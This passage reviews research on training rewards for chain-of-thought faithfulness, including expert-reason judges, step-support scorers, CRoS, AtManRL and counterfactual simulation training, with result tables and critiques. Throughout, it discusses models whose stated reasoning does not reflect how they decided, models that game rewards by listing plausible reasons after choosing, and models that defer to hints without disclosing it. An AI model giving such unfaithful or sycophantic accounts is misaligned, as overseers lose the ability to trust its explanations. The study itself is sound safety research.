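Wang, Liu and colleagues matched whole reasons instead of entities when they trained judge models to compare two responses. They used GPT-5 to split experts' comments into separate, concrete reasons, such as an advertisement exceeding its 100-character limit, and to drop vague ones. They rewarded the judge for finding these reasons only if its verdict was also right.

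Compared with rewarding the verdict alone, this raised a 14-billion-parameter judge's accuracy from 83.6% to 86.7% on one benchmark and from 70.0% to 79.1% on another. A 30-billion-parameter judge improved by 2.2 and 6.3 points. The reasons changed too:

| Measure | Before training | Verdict reward only | Reasons and verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' reasons found, same kind of data | 25% | 21% | 37% |
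| Experts' reasons found, creative writing with new annotators | 24% | 17% | 25% |
| Reasons that praise one response without comparing the two | 18% | 62% | 0.05% |

The combined reward prevented the decline that came with the verdict reward, but on creative writing the judge found only slightly more of the experts' reasons than before training.

These are measures of agreement with experts, and two other findings suggest that a judge can agree with experts without deciding the way they do. During training, the judges earned almost the same reward for their verdicts with or without the reward for reasons, so they did not need the experts' reasons to choose correctly. When Wang, Liu and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, the model's verdicts began to contradict them. Multiplying the two rewards discourages that contradiction, but a judge that picks the winner first and then lists the reasons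 an expert would give can still earn full reward. One way to test whether a judge uses its stated reasons would be to shorten the advertisement to under 100 characters and see whether the verdict changes.

### Scoring whether each step is right

A process reward can score each reasoning step without comparing it to a reference rationale. The idea developed in mathematics. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues raised an early concern that models rewarded only for their answers learn shortcuts. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues released *Let's Verify Step by Step* with PRM800K, a dataset of labels for individual steps in mathematical solutions. Developers use these labels to train process reward models that score new steps. Later projects produced such labels automatically by checking outcomes.

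It is harder to judge whether a step is right when the argument is about a legal passage or an encyclopedia article. Pham, Le and Luu (2026), in *GRACE*, ask whether the documents supplied with a question support each step, either directly or by valid inference. They call this "context faithfulness" and distinguish it from "process faithfulness", which is whether the text reflects how the model decided. The documents can support a step that doesn't reflect how the model decided, and vice versa.

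Human annotators labeled 2,044 steps in rationales from ten models on logic-exam questions and questions that require linking facts from several passages. Of the rationales with at least one unsupported step, 49.5% reached the correct answer, so an outcome reward would have reinforced them.

Pham and colleagues then trained a scorer on 29,612 other steps that language models had labeled, and added its score to the answer reward in GRPO. The table gives results for the smallest and largest models. Answer scores are F1, and the last two columns give the share of steps that each of two judge models rated as supported.

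| Model and training | Logic answers | Linked-fact answers | Supported steps (Qwen) | Supported steps (Gemma) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters, untrained | 50.7 | 17.7 | 67.7% | 68.2% |
| Answer reward | 53.5 | 39.1 | 63.6% | 64.8% |
| Answer and step rewards | 56.0 | 40.1 | 74.6% | 74.1% |
| 8 billion parameters, untrained | 69.7 | 53.2 | 78.3% | 78.4% |
| Answer reward | 73.5 | 60.2 | 76.1% | 77.5% |
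| Answer and step rewards | 73.9 | 63.5 | 79.1% | 79.8% |

The step reward improved both answers and support, and reversed the loss of support that the answer reward caused in these two models. For a 4-billion-parameter model, which the table omits, the step reward raised support by only about 1 point over the answer reward.

The Qwen judge was also one of the three models that labeled the scorer's training data, so its ratings partly reflect agreement with its own earlier labels. The scorer also makes mistakes. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same labels had an F1 of 71 when Pham and colleagues tested it against the human annotators. The experiments used only the two kinds of task the scorer was trained on, so they do not show whether the benefit extends to other tasks.

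Even a perfect scorer would not tell model A from model B in the pencil problem, because both print the same correct steps. The scorer would also penalize model A for writing down a mistake and then using it, although that rationale is faithful. *AtManRL* (Höth, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) describes process rewards as improving plausibility, since these rewards measure agreement with an outside evaluator.

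Step rewards might still help indirectly. In the earlier example, mistakes in 5% of attempts gave model B, which ignores its working, an average advantage of 0.05. If a step reward reduces those mistakes to 1% of attempts, the advantage shrinks to 0.01. This weakens an incentive to ignore the working without creating one to use it.

It can also remove a warning sign, since a correct answer after an incorrect step gives readers reason to suspect that the answer didn't come from the stated reasoning.

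Process reward models may not judge steps as their name suggests, either. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) had models write several solutions to each mathematics problem and used a reward model to select the best. They then altered what the reward model could see. Both columns of the table give average accuracy on four benchmarks using process reward models.

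| What the reward model saw | Qwen 7B, best of 16 | Llama 1B, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| No reward model used | 64.4% | 24.8% |
| Question and solution | 66.5% | 33.0% |
| Solution without the question | 66.1% | 31.1% |
| Question and first half of the solution | 64.6% | 29.7% |
| Solution with a question from another problem | 65.4% | 23.2% |

Roughly four-fifths of the benefit remained in both cases when the question was removed. Xu, Dong and colleagues conclude that reward models respond more to a solution's coherence than to whether it follows from the question. "Causality" in their title refers to the link between question and solution, not to the computation inside the model that generated the solution.

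The conclusion is a little strong, because a solution usually repeats the numbers in the problem, so a reward model can often infer the question from the solution. For Llama, selecting solutions with a reward model that was given the wrong question worked worse than using no reward model, which suggests that the reward model did compare the question with the solution. Still, these models can fairly be described as rewarding consistency between texts, and a language model can write consistent reasoning without using it to reach its answer.

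### Rewarding text that affects the answer

The rewards for causal importance and sufficiency described earlier are meant to measure the rationale's effect on the answer, by cutting the rationale or hiding the question. But pressure on visible reasoning can make it look better while informing readers less. Yu, Chen and colleagues found that adding the causal importance reward, which favors sensitivity to cuts, to an outcome reward shortened rationales from an average of 1,890 tokens to 316. Only 30% of the shorter rationales explicitly derived the answer.

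Their alternative, CRoS, keeps every step and changes only the order. It treats each line of the rationale as a step, shuffles the lines twice, and calculates

score = log P(answer | original order) − average of log P(answer | shuffled order),

with each log probability averaged over the tokens in the answer. If the value is −0.1 for the original order and −0.7 and −0.9 for the two shuffled versions, the score is 0.7. Within each GRPO group, correct responses with higher scores earn more reward. Wrong answers earn nothing from this part of the reward, so a model cannot profit from depending on nonsense that leads to a wrong answer.

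To check that CRoS does not simply track where information appears, Yu, Chen and colleagues put a sentence revealing the answer at different points in a rationale. CRoS scores ranged from 0.07 to 0.12, while scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.68 for a measure based on cutting and from 0.36 to 0.54 for one based on inserted mistakes. The researchers interpret the narrow range as a sign of robustness. But if CRoS naturally gives smaller numbers, ratios are a fairer comparison. Its highest score was 1.7 times its lowest, compared with 2.7 times for cutting and 1.5 times for inserted mistakes.

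A bigger limitation is that a frozen copy of the original model calculates the probabilities, not the model in training. The score therefore depends only on the question, the rationale and the answer, so two trained models that write the same text for a question earn the same score. CRoS rewards rationales whose order matters to the original model, so it can affect how the trained model uses its own rationale only indirectly.

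There may be such an effect. Yu, Chen and colleagues measured their 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the kinds of puzzle it had not trained on. They also planted hints in a wide range of puzzles and measured how often the rationale mentioned a hint that had changed the answer. None of the rewards had trained the model to mention hints.

| Training | Accuracy, main test | Accuracy, many samples per puzzle | Hints acknowledged | Sycophancy score |
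|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.0% | 36.0% | 20.2% | 0.106 |
| Outcome reward | 41.8% | 44.2% | 18.8% | 0.139 |
| Outcome and causal importance | 34.2% | 34.0% | 10.7% | 0.191 |
| Outcome and CRoS | 46.8% | 45.8% | 34.0% | 0.218 |

CRoS raised the acknowledgment rate by 15 points over the outcome reward, on a test it did not train for. This is the clearest sign in these studies that rewarding a rationale's effect on the answer can make it more informative about something other than the answer. CRoS was also more accurate by 5 points in the main test, but by only 1.6 points when the researchers drew many samples per puzzle, which should be the more reliable figure.

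CRoS increased disclosure, but it also produced the highest sycophancy score of any method tested (last column), where sycophancy means the tendency to defer to a hint. If the score is the share of questions on which the model follows a hint, we can estimate that it follows one without disclosing it on about 11% of questions with the outcome reward (0.139 × 0.812) and about 14% with CRoS (0.218 × 0.66). Someone reading the CRoS rationales would catch a larger share of the answers that followed a hint but might also miss more of them in total.

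The CRoS model was also less likely to decline questions that have no answer. On one set of these, it declined 4.0%, compared with 7.6% for the model trained with the outcome reward. Yu, Chen and colleagues suggest that both problems arise because the model relies on its rationale, so an answer that appears there for a bad reason is more likely to become the final answer.

Höth and colleagues' method, AtManRL, measures influence inside the model by manipulating attention, the mechanism through which a language model draws on earlier tokens. For each response, it weakens attention to the whole rationale, then runs 200 optimization steps to restore attention where this makes the answer likely again. The tokens whose attention must be restored are the ones that influenced the answer. Adding this measure to the outcome reward is meant to favor rationales with more such tokens.

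However, the published formula seems to do the reverse. It divides each final attention setting by the starting one, so the result is 1 if no attention has returned and 0 if all of it has. Either the formula contains a misprint or the reward is higher for text the model doesn't need.

Höth and colleagues compared AtManRL with the outcome reward alone on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. With AtManRL, rationales for grade-school mathematics shrank from 187 tokens to 104 and contained a larger share of numbers and symbols. The share of problems solved in at least one of four attempts barely changed, from 90.0% to 89.6%. On general-knowledge questions, rationales were 46% shorter, and the share solved went from 78.5% to 78.6%.

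Shorter rationales with the same accuracy suggest that the model had been writing text it did not need, but they do not show that it relies on the text that remains. Höth and colleagues say that a rationale can influence the answer without being faithful, and they leave tests of faithfulness to future work. They also warn that the reward may discourage a model from writing down corrections to its own mistakes.

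### Rewarding disclosure of what changed the answer

Another approach is to find something that changes the model's answer and reward the model for disclosing it. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (CST) adds a cue to a question, such as the user's opinion, and has the model reason and answer. A second model, the simulator, reads the rationale and predicts what the first model would answer without the cue. The rationale counts as good if the prediction is right.

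When a rationale fails this simulator test, the model gets up to ten attempts to rewrite it so that it states the cue's influence and passes. Training then makes the successful rationales more likely and the failed ones less likely. This resembles SFT on reference rationales, except that each reference must predict the behavior of the model that learns from it, which a teacher's explanation of the correct answer need not do.

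In one published case, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat a donut her husband had been saving, and says she thinks it was not. Without her opinion, the model would have answered that it was wrong. Before training, the model mentioned her opinion in its rationale but justified agreeing with her by calling the matter minor, without stating that her view had influenced its answer. After training, it argued that eating the donut was inconsiderate, wrote that it would adjust its response to match her view, and again agreed with her.

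The paper scores disclosure with the geometric mean of two rates:

G-mean = √(share of influential cues detected × share of harmless cues correctly dismissed).

On a set of sentence pairs, CST raised detection for the 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS model from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. Its G-mean, which is 0 for a model that flags every cue or none, rose from about 34% to about 92%. Across four datasets, gains ranged from 31 to 48 points.

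The improvement carried over to some new situations but not to others:

- **Unseen cues:** a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model's G-mean rose from 35% to 70% on cues that were not in its training data.
- **Other datasets:** a smaller GPT-OSS model gained 28 to 47 points on three datasets it had not trained on.
- **Cues against an answer:** for notes marking an option as incorrect, the Qwen model's G-mean rose only from 53% to 57%, compared with 34% to 72% for cues that favored an answer.
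- **Altered questions without cues:** training on these separately raised prediction accuracy by only about 2 points, and improvements did not transfer between them and the cues.

Accuracy usually fell by 1 or 2 points, though the researchers suspect that also rewarding correct answers could prevent this. The models also mostly kept following the cues, since CST rewards them for admitting a cue's influence, not for resisting it. CRoS is meant to make the answer depend on the text, whereas CST mainly changes the text to fit how the model already answers. That may be enough for someone who reads rationales to detect bias, but CST would not distinguish models A and B, which give the same answers to altered pencil problems.

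Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, use a simpler reward. They insert either a random word or someone's opinion into a question and record whether the answer changes. The model then explains its answer and earns

reward = 1 if it mentions an insertion that changed its answer or omits one that did not, and 0 otherwise.

Half of the insertions in the training data changed the answer, so a model that always mentioned them would earn an average of only 0.5. The test measures the correlation between whether an insertion influenced the answer and whether the model mentioned it, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. If the model mentions half of the insertions, a correlation of 0.66 means that the two agree in roughly 83% of cases.

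With random words inserted, GRPO with this reward raised the correlation from near zero to 0.54 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and to 0.40 for a Qwen model of the same size. With opinions inserted, Cheah and colleagues report 0.66 and 0.61. They give the same two figures for a separate experiment in which SFT taught the models to say whether an insertion had changed their answers, so one pair may be a copying error. Detecting an influence and disclosing it are evidently separate skills, because the SFT models could detect an influence when asked but still did not mention it in their explanations.

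The gains from GRPO extended to new datasets, with correlations of up to 0.69, but hardly at all to new kinds of insertion. The Llama model trained on random words reached a correlation of only 0.18 on opinions. Training on opinions did not help with random words, and the Qwen model's gains did not transfer in either direction.

Before training, Cheah and colleagues recorded which insertions changed the model's answers. They did not update these labels during training, so the reward may rely on labels that no longer match the model. They also did not measure how training affected task accuracy. Because the model writes each explanation after its answer, the explanation can describe what influenced the answer but cannot have helped produce it. The reward therefore suits explanations written for a reader better than chains of thought.

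### The rewards compared

Studies of similarity, content and step rewards mostly provide evidence about accuracy or agreement. Of the rewards aimed at faithfulness, CRoS and CST have the best evidence, because both improved disclosure in tests that differed from their training. The table shows gains over an otherwise similar reward without the added term, except in the last two rows, which compare models before and after training.

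| Reward | What it pays for | What can satisfy it without faithfulness | Best evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to a reference | Words, embeddings or steps close to the reference | A fluent copy that the model does not use | Gulluk and Gevaert: accuracy up 3.0 points on medical images; no causal test |
| Knowledge-graph path | Naming the entities on a known chain of facts | Naming them without connecting them or using them | *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*: accuracy up 2.7 points in the best setup; faithfulness not measured |
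| Experts' reasons and a correct verdict | Finding the reasons experts gave and choosing correctly | Choosing first, then listing reasons an expert would give | Wang, Liu and colleagues: accuracy up 2 to 9 points; more agreement with experts |
| Step support | Steps that the supplied documents support | Valid steps that play no part in the answer | Pham and colleagues: supported steps up 1 to 11 points, with better answers |
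| CRoS | Correct answers that become less likely when the steps are shuffled | Text whose order matters to the original model but not to the trained one | Yu, Chen and colleagues: hint acknowledgment up 15 points without training on hints; more sycophancy |
| AtManRL | Rationale tokens that influence the answer, according to the paper's description | Influential text that misstates or omits the real reasons | Höth and colleagues: rationales about 45% shorter at similar accuracy; faithfulness not tested |
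| CST | Rationales that let another model predict answers to altered questions | A correct report of a cue's effect alongside an inaccurate account of everything else | *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*: G-mean up 35 points on unseen cues; accuracy down 1 to 2 points |
| Mentioning only influential insertions | Mentioning an inserted word or opinion exactly when it changed the answer | Disclosing the insertion while misdescribing the rest of the decision | Cheah and colleagues: correlation up from near zero to between 0.4 and 0.7; little transfer to new kinds of insertion |
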